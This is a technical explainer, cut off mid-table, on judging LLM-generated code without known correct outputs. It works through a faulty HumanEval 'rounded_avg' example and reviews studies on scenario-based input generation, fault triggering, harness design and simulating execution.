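# Judging LLM-generated code from its behaviour on generated inputs, without known correct outputs

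## The problem of judging a program without knowing its correct outputs

A large language model (LLM) can write a program from a description in plain language, but the person who asked for it still has to find out whether it works. The usual method is testing, which means running the program on chosen inputs and checking the results. Checking is the hard part, because the tester has to know what the right results are.

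In software engineering, a test oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output on a given input is correct, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. The standard survey is *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015). *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 more recent studies, explains the problem with a function that should return true for leap years. The function correctly returns false for 1900, but a tester who knows only the rule that years divisible by four are leap years would mark that output wrong.

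A tester can look up the rule for leap years. Elaine Weyuker described a harder case, which she called non-testable programs. In a definition that Barr and colleagues quote, these are programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", so nobody would need them if the answer were already known.

The same difficulty now arises in everyday programming. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) considers a user who has a description and one generated program, but no test cases, examples or anyone to ask. Many such users have little programming experience and tend to trust an LLM's answers too much.

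A model can write complete tests, each with an input and the expected output. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), Konstantinou and colleagues found that such tests tend to record what the code does instead of what it should do. In a follow-up study, fault detection fell from 25% to about 14% when models wrote the tests from faulty code. Alternatively, a model can generate only the inputs. The program is run on them to produce the outputs, and a model then judges whether each output fits the description.

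### A small faulty program

HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems for evaluating code-writing models, includes a function named `rounded_avg`. Given two positive integers, n and m, it must average the integers from n through m, round the average to the nearest integer and return the result in binary. If n is greater than m, it must return -1. Python writes binary numbers with the prefix `0b`, so the input (1, 5), which gives an average of 3, should return `'0b11'`.

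Tufano, Chandel and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Code Coverage without Execution*, print a correct solution. Lightly rewritten for readability, it is:

```python
def rounded_avg(n, m):
    if n > m:
        return -1
    total = 0
    for number in range(n, m + 1):
        total = total + number
    count = m - n + 1
    return bin(round(total / count))
```

Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, offer a faulty version as an example of what an LLM might plausibly write. With the same light rewriting, it is:

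```python
def rounded_avg(n, m):
    total = 0
    for number in range(n, m + 1):
        total = total + number
    count = m - n + 1
    return bin(round(total / count))
```

The faulty version lacks the opening check. When n is at most m, the two programs return the same result. When n is greater than m, the faulty version's loop has nothing to add up, so the sum stays at 0, and the last line divides it by m − n + 1. On (7, 5) the divisor is −1 and the program returns `'0b0'`, binary for zero. On (6, 5) the divisor is 0 and Python stops with a division error. The correct answer in both cases is -1.

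The description also doesn't say how to round halves. The average of the integers from n to m is (n + m)/2, which ends in a half whenever n + m is odd, so "nearest integer" could mean either neighbour. *Document round half to even rule for floats* (Dickinson, 2013) confirmed that Python 3's `round` picks the even neighbour by design. HumanEval's original text includes the example (20, 33), whose average is 26.5, with the expected result `'0b11010'`, or 26. Rounding halves up, as many people learned at school, gives 27.

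This gap has already caused trouble. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examines two Rust versions of the function, one that rounds halves down and one that rounds them up. The audit labels the version that rounds up as correct, but it returns 27 for HumanEval's own example, (20, 33), where the expected output is 26. The version that rounds down returns 26 for that example but fails HumanEval's test on (185, 546), returning 365 instead of 366. Without the examples, a careful reader could defend either 26 or 27 for (20, 33).

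### Faults, and what it takes to notice one

The *specification* is the plain-language description of what the program should do, and it is the only thing the tester assumes to be right. For `rounded_avg`, it consists of the rules above without HumanEval's examples, because each example gives a known correct output. The *candidate program* is the generated program being judged, here the version without the check. An *input* is whatever the tester gives the program for one run, such as the pair (7, 5), and the *output* is what the program returns.

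An *execution trace* is the record of one run. It contains the input and either the output, an exception or a timeout. It can also contain intermediate values, such as `total` after each pass through the loop. In most published work on this problem, the trace is only the input and output; Tambon and Papadakis, for example, give the judging model nothing else about the run. A *reference solution* is a program that people accept as correct, like the first listing. Experimenters use one to label candidate programs as right or wrong, but the user here has none.

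A *fault* is a defect in the program's text. Lecture notes by Johnson, in *Chapter 1 & 2 Highlights*, separate it from a failure, which is incorrect behaviour that someone outside the program could see. A program can carry a fault for years without failing. Praphamontripong (2026) gives four conditions for a tester to observe a failure:

- the run reaches the faulty place in the code;
- the fault puts the program into a wrong internal state;
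- the wrong state spreads to the output;
- the tester observes the part that is wrong.

An input *triggers* a fault when it makes the output wrong, which requires the first three conditions. The tester *detects* the fault only if they also recognise that the output is wrong. In `rounded_avg`, the input (1, 5) does not trigger the fault. The input (7, 5) does, but a tester in a hurry could accept the output `'0b0'` because it is a well-formed binary number. Faults can therefore escape because the inputs are poor or because the tester misjudges the outputs, and better inputs don't help with the second problem.

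Line coverage, a record of which lines of code have run, is a common check on the quality of inputs, but it fails on this example. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues point out that (1, 5) and (7, 13) each execute every line of the faulty program. Adding (7, 5) executes no new line, so a tool that measures only line coverage would treat it as redundant, even though it is the only one of the three inputs that reveals the fault. The fault is missing code, and only the specification shows that the code should be there.

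### Correctness on typical inputs

Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Some programs give the right answer on every input and others don't, so no general procedure can check correctness. A mathematician can still prove a short program such as `rounded_avg` correct. But the proof needs an exact statement of the right behaviour, which a description in ordinary language may not provide, as the trouble with rounding halves shows.

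Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, respond to the theorem by asking a weaker question: is the program right on a typical input? They assume a probability distribution over inputs that reflects how people would use the program. Let X be an input drawn from that distribution, π the candidate program and f* the function that the specification describes. The error of the program is then

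error = P( π(X) ≠ f*(X) ),

the probability that the program gives a wrong answer on a random typical input. (Valentin and colleagues also average over the different programs that a model might generate for the same task. For one candidate program, π is fixed.)

A program's error depends heavily on the distribution of inputs. Suppose users pick n and m independently and uniformly from 1 to 100. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 4,950 have n greater than m, and the faulty `rounded_avg` is wrong on all of them, so its error is 49.5%. If users put the larger number first only once in a thousand calls, the error falls to 0.1%, and if they never do, it is zero. Any error above zero proves that the program has a fault, but a program with zero error may still have one that typical use does not trigger.

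Computing this error directly requires f*, which the user doesn't have, so the user can only estimate it with oracles that are incomplete or fallible.

### Partial oracles

Barr and colleagues define a test oracle as a partial function that accepts or rejects some runs and may be undefined on others. They compare every real oracle with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no test oracle is both. Several kinds of oracle can still be used without reference outputs.

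The simplest check is whether the program crashes. A program that stops with an unexpected error has almost certainly gone wrong, and you can tell this without knowing what the program is for. Barr and colleagues call this an implicit oracle, and note that crashing can be acceptable in some systems. For `rounded_avg`, the check catches the division error on (6, 5) but misses the incorrect output `'0b0'` on (7, 5). Under the uniform distribution above, only 99 of the 4,950 wrong results are crashes, so this check alone would miss 98%.

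A tester can also check for a property that every correct output must have, without knowing the correct output. Any number that `rounded_avg` returns, other than -1, must lie between n and m. Zero does not lie between 5 and 7, so this check exposes the fault on (7, 5). It would not expose a program that simply returned n. Testers call a property that relates several runs to each other a metamorphic relation. Barr and colleagues give the example of the exponential function, whose results for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1. The main obstacle is finding good relations, which people usually work out by hand.

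Comparing the outputs of two programs written for the same task requires no stated property. Davis and Weyuker introduced this idea under the name pseudo-oracle, with the condition that the second program should come from a different team or use a different programming language. If the two programs disagree on an input that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, though the disagreement does not reveal which. Valentin and colleagues use this fact to define incoherence as the probability that two programs sampled for the same specification give different outputs on a generated input. The comparison misses mistakes that the programs share, such as when both omit the check on n and m in the same way. Mughal and Bilal therefore rank consensus among programs from one model below comparison with independently developed code.

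The remaining option is to give an LLM the specification, an input and the program's output, and have it decide whether the output meets the specification for that input. This oracle applies most widely, since it can judge any output that the model can read. However, the model can make mistakes that a crash detector cannot, such as miscalculating an average or misreading a rule.

Mughal and Bilal suggest deciding how far to trust such a verdict by asking what one could point to in its defence. In 35 of their 83 studies the oracle rests mainly on a specification, and in 17 it rests only on the model's own knowledge. They present their ranking of these sources as a conceptual claim and did not measure error rates, but the test is useful. For example, the specification's sentence about -1 supports rejecting `'0b0'` on (7, 5), but no sentence supports rejecting 26 as the answer for (20, 33),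 which rests only on the convention of rounding up.

Even a little trusted information would make all of this easier. Tambon and Papadakis contrast their setting with AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions that generates millions of programs and discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement. They also describe TiCoder, in which a user confirms test cases before the model writes more code. One of HumanEval's four examples for `rounded_avg` is the input (7, 5) with the result -1, and running the faulty version once on that input would expose it. Wrong programs can pass a small set of examples, but any failure on a correct example is solid evidence that the program is wrong.

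### The procedure

Someone who has only the specification and the candidate program can combine these pieces into a procedure of five steps.

1. Generate inputs. A model reads the specification and lists scenarios, which are classes of inputs that the specification treats alike, such as "n is greater than m". It then writes some inputs for each.
2. Run the candidate program on every input and save the trace.
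3. Judge each output. A model in the role of judge reads the specification with one input and its output, and returns a verdict, CORRECT or INCORRECT.
4. Combine the verdicts. The agreement score is the share of tested inputs whose outputs the judge called CORRECT, and the user accepts the program if the score reaches a chosen threshold.
5. Estimate what the tests missed, above all in parts of the input space from which no tested input came.

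Tambon and Papadakis's method, TRAILS, covers the first four steps. Comparing several programs, or several runs of one program, can supplement the judge in the third step.

For the inputs (1, 5), (7, 13) and (7, 5), the faulty `rounded_avg` returns `'0b11'`, `'0b1010'` and `'0b0'`. A judge that makes no mistakes would label the first two outputs CORRECT and the third INCORRECT, for an agreement score of 2/3. A single INCORRECT from such a judge would be enough to reject the program, but real judges make mistakes, which is why the score and the threshold are needed. Without (7, 5), the score rises to 2/2 and the user accepts the faulty program, even though the judge labelled both remaining outputs correctly.

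## Generating test inputs from the specification

A judge can catch a faulty program only if some test input makes it give a wrong output. The first step is therefore to look for such inputs, without knowing whether the program has a fault or what the fault might be.

### Four ways to obtain inputs

The easiest method is to draw random values of the right type. For `rounded_avg`, a few lines of code can draw n and m independently from 1 to 100. If a fault affects a share p of all pairs, k random pairs miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The faulty `rounded_avg` is wrong on 49.5% of pairs, so ten random pairs would miss its fault about once in a thousand attempts. If another program were wrong only when n equals m, which is true of 1% of pairs, ten random pairs would miss that fault about 90% of the time. Random generation also works poorly when valid inputs have a strict format, because a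 random string is almost never a valid date or email address.

Mutation starts from a few valid inputs, or seeds, and changes them slightly. HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests, got its extra inputs from a model and from hand-written mutation code. Tambon and Papadakis decided against mutation for TRAILS. Someone would have to write mutation code for every type of object, and a change can break one of the specification's conditions on inputs. Subtracting 1 from n in (1, 5), for example, gives (0, 5), which is invalid because n must be positive. Small changes also explore the possible inputs slowly. If each mutation changes one number by 1, getting from (1, 5) to a pair with n greater than m takes five mutations.

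A model can also write concrete inputs directly from the specification. This requires no mutation code and works for formats that random generation cannot handle. However, Tambon and Papadakis expect the model to concentrate on common cases, and the faults may lie in uncommon ones. They instead ask the model for scenarios first, then for a few inputs in each.

*AutoCode* (2025) describes a system that combines these methods for competition problems. It tries every combination of small values, draws random and extreme values, and builds inputs that make inefficient programs run slowly. A separate program then removes the invalid inputs.

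### From a description to scenarios

The two-step method is much older than language models. *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) describes it for human testers working from specifications in ordinary language. The method assumes that if a program should treat a class of inputs alike, any member of the class will expose a fault about as well as any other.

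The tester reads the specification and lists the program's parameters and anything in its environment that could change the result, such as the contents of a file. Each property that matters becomes a *category*, and the tester divides each category into *choices*. For a sorting program, one category is the size of the array, and its choices might be 0, 1, 2 to 100, and more than 100. A *test frame* is a combination of choices from different categories. To turn a frame into a test, the tester picks a concrete value for each choice.

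Ostrand and Balcer's main example is `find`, a command that prints the lines of a file containing a given pattern. They identify seven categories, with 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2 choices, which makes 1,944 combinations. Constraints between choices remove impossible combinations, such as an empty pattern that contains several blanks, and leave 678. Some choices always cause the same error, such as a file name that doesn't exist, and need only one test each. Marking four of these reduces the total to 125. The tester then marks three unusual or redundant choices for a single test each, which leaves 40 combinations.

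The same analysis of `rounded_avg` is short. One category is the order of the two numbers, with n below, equal to or above m. Another is whether their average is a whole number or ends in one half. That makes six combinations. If n equals m, the average is always whole, so one combination is impossible. If n is above m, the function must return -1 whatever the average, so two combinations merge into one. Four scenarios are left:

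| Scenario | Basis in the specification | Two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| n below m, whole average | the rule for averaging | (1, 5), (7, 13) |
| n below m, average ending in one half | the words "nearest integer" | (1, 2), (2, 3) |
| n equal to m | the boundary of the rule about -1 | (1, 1), (4, 4) |
| n above m | the rule about -1 | (7, 5), (6, 5) |

Only the last row triggers the missing check. The second row shows why one input per scenario may be too few. The average of (1, 2) is 1.5, which becomes 2 whether a program rounds halves up or to the nearest even number. The average of (2, 3) is 2.5, which becomes 3 if halves round up but 2 if they round to even, so a tester who tried only (1, 2) would miss the difference.

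In the ideal case, which Weyuker and Ostrand called a *revealing subdomain*, the program is either right on every input or wrong on every input, so a single test is enough. The scenario "n above m" is revealing for the faulty `rounded_avg`. The scenario with halves is not revealing for a program that uses the wrong rounding convention, because the program still gets half of those inputs right.

Ostrand and Balcer also observed that searching for categories often uncovers gaps in the specification, such as the missing rule for rounding halves.

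They applied their own method to part of a programming environment with 91 high-level procedures, wrote 1,022 tests and found 39 faults. An independent group then tested the same software and found 19 more, so even a careful human analysis had missed about a third of the faults eventually found.

### How TRAILS generates inputs

In TRAILS, an LLM does the tester's work. It reads the specification and writes each scenario, including any preconditions (such as "n should be strictly positive"), as free text instead of formal notation. Tambon and Papadakis chose free text because some scenarios are hard to express as logical formulas, for example one in which the function should raise a particular error.

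In parallel, the model lists what the code needs in order to run. Some programs take a list of arguments, while others read typed or piped text from standard input. A program may also need temporary files or *mocks*, controllable stand-ins for outside services. For example, a mock can make a web request fail on command so that the tester can check how a function handles the failure. For `rounded_avg`, the model would list only two integer arguments.

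The model then uses this list to write inputs for each scenario. In their experiments, Tambon and Papadakis asked for three scenarios and kept at most three inputs for each, after repairing invalid inputs and removing duplicates. Each program therefore ran on at most nine inputs.

Three scenarios are one fewer than `rounded_avg` has. A model would have to merge two of them or leave one out, and a lot depends on which. Here are three lists that a hurried model might plausibly produce:

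- Concrete inputs without scenarios: (1, 5), (2, 8), (7, 13) and (10, 20).
- Scenarios by size: small numbers, with (1, 5) and (2, 6); large numbers, with (500, 900) and (1000, 2000); and neighbouring numbers, with (3, 4) and (7, 8).
- Scenarios by order: n below m, with (1, 5) and (7, 13); n equal to m, with (1, 1) and (4, 4); and n above m, with (7, 5) and (6, 5).

The first list tests the same scenario four times. The faulty program handles all six pairs in the second list correctly because n is below m in each, although the pairs look more varied. Two of their averages, 3.5 and 7.5, end in one half, but they round to 4 and 8 under either convention. The third list triggers the fault but includes no averages that end in one half.

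An easier way to cover all four scenarios for this function is to try all nine pairs of numbers from 1 to 3, which include both (1, 2) and (2, 3). Nine inputs is within the maximum in TRAILS. Few methods do better than trying every small value when a function takes two small integers, but this quickly becomes impractical for functions that take long texts or complicated objects.

A misleading description can also lead a model to leave a scenario out of its tests. *Verification Trap* (2026) reports an experiment in which the prompt falsely stated that an input list was sorted. The models then wrote fewer tests with unsorted lists, the tests that could have contradicted the statement. If a description of `rounded_avg` wrongly stated that m is always the larger number, a model might likewise stop testing pairs such as (7, 5).

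Scenarios can come from the code instead of the specification. In *LLM Based Input Space Partitioning Testing for Library APIs*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model read the source code of Java methods, describe different kinds of input in words and then build one input of each kind. On 2,205 methods from ten libraries, the tests covered 67.82% of branches on average, more than tests from EvoSuite, an established tool that searches for inputs automatically. They also triggered 404 exceptions or errors and led to the discovery of 13 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

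This works well for crashes and security holes. It is riskier when the fault is missing code, as in `rounded_avg`, because the program contains nothing that would lead the model to test n above m separately. TRAILS avoids this problem by taking its scenarios from the specification and using the code only to find out how to run it.

### Whether asking for scenarios first helps

Tambon and Papadakis compared TRAILS as a whole with other methods, so their results do not show how much the scenarios contribute. Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, tested their contribution directly, though on a different task. They had a model write many programs for the same specification, ran them all on the same generated inputs and selected one by comparing their behaviour. This task also needs inputs that make right and wrong programs behave differently.

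Jiang and colleagues tested 18 configurations, running three Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3 Flash and 3.1 Flash Lite) at three levels of reasoning effort on HumanEval+ (164 tasks) and MBPP+, a similar benchmark (378 tasks). For each task, the model normally wrote 50 programs and ten *sketches*, which are short descriptions of a kind of input, such as "an empty list". Each sketch yielded five concrete inputs, giving 50 inputs per task. They prompted the model for sketches that target different classes of behaviour, and suggested edge cases, boundary values, typical cases and special structures such as reversed lists.

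To isolate the effect of the inputs, the researchers fixed a pool of 100 programs per task and changed only the source of the inputs. They did this in three configurations on HumanEval+. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which their own selection rule, SemanticVote, picked a correct program.

| Source of inputs | 3.1 Pro, low effort | 3 Flash, medium effort | 3.1 Flash Lite, low effort |
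|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches, then instances | 99.3 | 97.2 | 95.1 |
| Concrete inputs directly from the model | 97.8 | 95.8 | 94.5 |
| Random values of the right type | 94.2 | 89.4 | 93.9 |
| Only the examples in the task description | 95.0 | 86.6 | 90.9 |

Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other selection rules. Across all three rules, sketches beat direct generation by 0.6 to 2.1 percentage points. They beat random values by up to 8.5 points and the examples by up to 11.3.

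The advantage over direct generation is consistent but small, at one to three tasks out of the 139 to 164 in each configuration. The nine comparisons also share the same tasks and programs, so they are not independent. The advantage over random values and examples is much more convincing. Most of the improvement came from using a model to write the inputs, and asking it for scenarios first added a little more.

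The effect may be larger when there is only one candidate program. In this study, the largest group of programs that behaved alike contained, on average, 38 to 48 of the 50 programs in a pool. If the inputs miss a fault, a faulty program can be grouped with the correct ones, but the program selected will probably still be correct. If the only candidate is faulty and the inputs miss the fault, the user is left with a faulty program.

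The rule for combining the results hardly mattered. SemanticVote groups programs that behave identically on every input and picks from the largest group, preferring groups that never crash. Weighted voting also groups programs by their outputs, but gives more weight to programs that run successfully on more inputs. MBR-Exec scores each program by how many others agree with it on each input. With the same inputs, the three rules scored within 1.4 points of one another in the input comparison. SemanticVote showed no statistically significant difference from either of the other two in any of the 18 configurations.

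One simpler rule discards every program that raises an error on any generated input, then takes the most common pattern of outputs. It scored 19 to 52 points below the best of the other rules. Models sometimes write inputs that the specification does not allow, and a correct program may crash on them, so the rule discards some correct programs.

More inputs brought diminishing returns. In a separate test with 3 Flash, the success rate was 95.1% with five inputs, 96.3% with ten, and 97.0% with both 30 and 50. This suggests that TRAILS's limit of nine is reasonable for short functions like those in HumanEval, if the inputs are well chosen.

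Better inputs could not correct every wrong selection. SemanticVote chose a wrong program 119 times, on only 52 tasks, when a correct one was available. In these cases the correct behaviour was not the most common one in the pool. On MBPP+, at medium and high effort, 3 Flash scored 95.2% with a single program written without random sampling, compared with 91.0% to 92.3% using the three rules. More reasoning effort did not reliably improve the rules' results, possibly because it made the programs more alike.

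### How many faults generated inputs trigger

A more direct test is to run generated inputs on programs that are known to be wrong. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, TestCase-Eval, which contains 500 problems from 2024 contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, and 100,000 incorrect solutions that people submitted there.

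The benchmark has two tasks. In *fault coverage*, the model sees only the problem description and writes N inputs. If F(t) is the set of incorrect programs that fail on input t, and F_total is the set of all incorrect programs for the problem, the score is

Cov@N = |F(t₁) ∪ F(t₂) ∪ … ∪ F(t_N)| / |F_total|,

the share of incorrect programs that fail on at least one of the inputs. In *fault exposure*, the model sees the description and one incorrect program, and writes a single input to make that program fail. The score is the share of programs for which it succeeds. Both scores measure triggering, not detection.

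Yang and colleagues tested 19 models. To estimate human performance, they had two strong competitive programmers do both tasks for 20 of the problems. The table gives scores, in percent, for the humans and some of the models.

| | Coverage, 1 input | Coverage, 20 inputs | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2 | 97.2 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8 | 95.7 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.8 | 90.9 | 34.3 |
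| GPT-4.1 | 45.3 | 80.0 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o | 36.4 | 73.5 | 31.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 30.4 | 65.3 | 33.8 |

With 20 inputs, the best model almost matched the humans on coverage, but its exposure score was less than half of theirs. The humans' score rose from 56.2% with one input to 93.3% when they could see the faulty code, while Qwen3-32B scored lower with the code than without it. The two tasks use different samples of programs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that these models gained little from reading the code.

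Two details of the setup affect the scores. In 439 of the 500 problems, one input can contain a batch of cases, so the coverage from one input can come from many cases rather than a single function call. The prompt also asked for small inputs, because the models' output length was limited. This may help explain why Qwen3-32B exposed 52.2% of programs that gave wrong answers but only 21.2% of those that were too slow, since slow programs often fail only on large inputs.

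Coverage scores can also be inflated because many incorrect programs share the same easily caught mistake. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded which tests each incorrect program fails as a row of zeros and ones, then chose programs whose rows are linearly independent and overlap as little as possible. Their benchmark, TC-Bench, keeps 9,347 incorrect programs for 877 problems, less than 2% of the original submissions. On a sample of 100 problems, tests from one method made nearly 100% of the unfiltered programs fail, but only slightly more than 50% of those in TC-Bench. Random samples of 20 programs per problem, like those in TestCase-Eval's exposure task, gave inflated scores similar to those from the unfiltered set.

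The best result on TC-Bench was 62.96%, from Claude 4 with a method that had access to a correct program. Methods without one reached at most about 36%, partly because the model had to produce the expected outputs itself, and Luo and colleagues discarded every test whose expected output was wrong. The procedure described here never asks a model for expected outputs, so the higher figure is probably a better guide to what its inputs could trigger.

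Those incorrect programs came from people. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) studied 73,785 faulty programs written by LLMs. Almost any test would trigger the fault in 59% of them. Selecting the hardest fault to trigger for each task from the rest left 6,066. Sets of LLM-written tests chosen to run as many statements as possible triggered 32.9% of these hard faults, and sets chosen to take as many branches as possible triggered 38.9%. A few ordinary inputs will therefore expose many faulty programs, but maximizing code coverage is a poor way to find the remaining faults.

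Newer models are much better at finding inputs that break a particular program. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a problem and a program and asked for a small generator that prints one input. They counted how many incorrect programs from two benchmarks, UOJ-Bench and USACO-Judge, failed on a valid generated input. In a single attempt without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 broke 75.69% of them, and the best model broke 81.51%. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67.06% of the programs in the harder part of UOJ-Bench, where each program had passed the standard tests until another user found an input that broke it. These scores are not directly comparable with TestCase-Eval's because the problems differ, but the low exposure scores of 2025 no longer describe the best models.

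Smaller models improve a lot when they can run code while they search. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found inputs that broke 16.10% of the incorrect programs when it had to answer at once, and 40.61% when it could run its own experiments first. After Deng and colleagues trained it for the task, it reached 62.67%. It had no reference solution during the search, so a user with one candidate program could let a model experiment in the same way and add the inputs it finds to those from the specification.

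## Running the program and recording what it does

Testers use a small program called a *harness* to pass each input to the candidate program, wait for the result and save an execution trace. The judge can use only what the harness saved, so the judge can miss a fault that the inputs triggered if the harness didn't record the fault's effects.

### What the harness saves

Jiang and colleagues run each program in a sandbox, a separate process that keeps it from damaging anything else on the computer, and stop it after five seconds. For each input, their harness saves one of three results:

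- the returned value, marked "ok";
- the type of exception, marked "err";
- a timeout.

The results for all the inputs, in order, make up the program's *execution fingerprint*. On four inputs, the two versions of `rounded_avg` have these fingerprints:

| Input | Correct version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | ok, `'0b11'` | ok, `'0b11'` |
| (7, 13) | ok, `'0b1010'` | ok, `'0b1010'` |
| (7, 5) | ok, `-1` | ok, `'0b0'` |
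| (6, 5) | ok, `-1` | err, `ZeroDivisionError` |

To save a returned value, the harness has to serialise it (turn it into text). Jiang and colleagues use Python's `repr`, which puts quotation marks around strings, so the number -1 is saved as `-1` and the string as `'-1'`. Python's `print` shows both as `-1`, so a judge reading printed output would miss the mistake if a program returned the string instead of the number.

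The harness also rounds floating-point numbers to six decimal places, because computers store most decimal fractions inexactly. In Python, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, which few users would call a fault. Rounding causes problems when the correct answers are tiny, because 0.0000004 becomes 0.

For exceptions, Jiang and colleagues save the type and drop the message, which may vary from run to run. That makes sense when a computer compares fingerprints for exact equality, but a judge that reads one result at a time could use the message, because the type alone gives fairly little information. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) scores how far apart two programs' results are on an input, from 0 for equal outputs to 1 for different ones. Two programs with different fingerprints that raise the same type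 of exception still score 0.6, because the same error can have different causes.

Time limits vary a lot, and He et al. allow only 0.2 seconds per input. No limit can distinguish a slow program from one that never finishes. For example, both versions of `rounded_avg` add up the numbers one at a time, so on (1, 1000000000) they would exceed either limit, although they would eventually return the right answer. This slowness is a fault only if the specification asks for speed.

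Some programs do not fit this scheme. A program that uses random numbers can have a different fingerprint on every run, and Jiang et al. did not test whether fixing the random seed would solve this. Other programs write files or have several acceptable outputs. He et al. encountered both problems on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that use many software libraries, and found exact comparison of outputs too brittle there. A judge can accept any output that meets the specification, but if the program is meant to write a file, the harness must save its contents.

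### Running the code or simulating it

A model could also read the program and predict what it would return, which needs no sandbox. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia et al., 2025) tested how well four reasoning models do this on 427 programs from HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. The study used five ordinary inputs, five edge cases and two invalid inputs for each program. The models were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and an OpenAI model (o4-mini in the abstract, GPT-4o in the tables).

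The models predicted outputs with 85% to 98% accuracy, depending on the model, the benchmark and the kind of input. Across all four models, the paper's counts work out to 5.9% wrong predictions on ordinary inputs and 10.8% on edge cases. For 33% to 44% of the programs, depending on the model, at least one of the five edge-case predictions was wrong. A judge who relied on these predictions would often be judging outputs that the program never produced.

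Arithmetic and other computation errors were the most common of the nine types that Abdollahi and colleagues identified. Models also skipped statements and sometimes reported runtime errors that did not occur. In one case, Claude listed eleven values for a loop over `range(-11, 0, -1)`, which never runs because the range is empty. The fault in `rounded_avg` also depends on an empty range, `range(7, 6)`.

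All 427 programs were the benchmarks' own correct solutions. Faulty programs may well be harder to simulate, because a model that predicts the output from what a program is meant to do will usually be right if the program is correct. With the faulty `rounded_avg`, for example, a model might skip the loop and compute (n + m)/2. This gives the right prediction on (1, 5), but on (7, 5) it gives 6, or `'0b110'`, while the program returns `'0b0'`.

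Long runs make simulation harder still, because small errors add up. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) illustrates this with a simple formula. If a model simulates each step correctly with probability a, and errors are independent, it gets all T steps right with probability a^T. With a = 0.98 and T = 50, that is about 36%. On (1, 100), the loop in `rounded_avg` runs 100 times, and the same formula gives 13%. The 98% is an illustration, not a measurement, and a model can sometimes recover from an error.

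Giving the model some real results corrects only some of its errors. When Abdollahi and colleagues supplied the correct value of a calculation that a model had got wrong, 58% of the computation errors disappeared. In the rest, the model misused the value or made another mistake.

Running the program may not be necessary. *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (Silva and Perera, 2026) presents DryRUN, in which a model plans a program, writes it, generates an input, traces the program on that input without executing it, and revises the code. The paper compares DryRUN with CodeSIM, which runs the code on the examples in the problem statement, on 80 recent LiveCodeBench problems. With GPT-5 mini, DryRUN solved 67.5% and CodeSIM 64.2%. With Gemini 3 Flash, DryRUN solved 69.6% and CodeSIM 74.6%. Both differences are within the variation between runs.

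However, simulation contributed little to this result. On the 37 hardest problems, GPT-5 mini solved 27.9% when it wrote the code directly and 48.7% after planning and two revisions of the plan. One round of simulation brought this to 47.8% and a second to 49.6%. A final clean-up of the code raised it to 53.2%. DryRUN also writes programs rather than judging them, so a wrong simulation leads only to a bad revision, which a later step may undo.

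Silva and Perera noticed that the model avoided inputs too large or complicated for it to trace. That keeps the simulation manageable, but a tester would miss any fault that appears only on large inputs. Silva and Perera suggest adding a sandbox to check the simulated results.

Running the code also takes little time. Jiang and colleagues needed 10 to 30 seconds for 2,500 runs per task, while the calls to the model took 90 to 700 seconds. Simulation is worth considering mainly when the code cannot run at all, for example because it needs hardware the tester does not have.

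### Outputs or intermediate values

The harness could also save intermediate values, such as `total` after each pass through the loop. Seeing that `count` was -1 might help a judge notice that `'0b0'` is wrong for (7, 5), even though whether the output is right depends only on the specification, the input and the output.

Intermediate values can also reveal a fault that doesn't show in the output. Suppose a version of `rounded_avg` starts `total` at 1 instead of 0. On (1, 5) it computes 16/5 = 3.2, and on (7, 13) it computes 71/7 ≈ 10.1. These round to the correct averages, 3 and 10, so the fault is visible only in the intermediate values.

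Most of the evidence on intermediate values comes from repair, in which a model tries to fix a faulty program. The repairing model has usually been told that the program is wrong and must find where, whereas a judge must decide whether anything is wrong. Results on repair are therefore only weak evidence of what would help a judge.

In theory, more information can only help. Adnan and Kuhn write L for the line that contains the fault, τ for the full trace, y for the returned value and b for the bare verdict of pass or fail. The mutual information I(L; o) measures how many bits of uncertainty about L the feedback o removes. For a given program and test, the trace determines the returned value, and the returned value determines the verdict, so

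I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ).

This limits what a perfect reader could learn. A model may not use the extra information, and a long trace may distract it.

Adnan and Kuhn tested four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first had five attempts to repair its failing programs using ordinary error messages. The researchers then repeated the repair process on the tasks where the program still gave a wrong answer, this time with the runtime values written as comments beside each line. As a control, the models started over six times without any feedback. The table shows how many of the remaining failures each method fixed.

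| Benchmark | Remaining failures | Trace of one failing test | Traces of all failing tests | Starting afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 299 | 261 | 227 |
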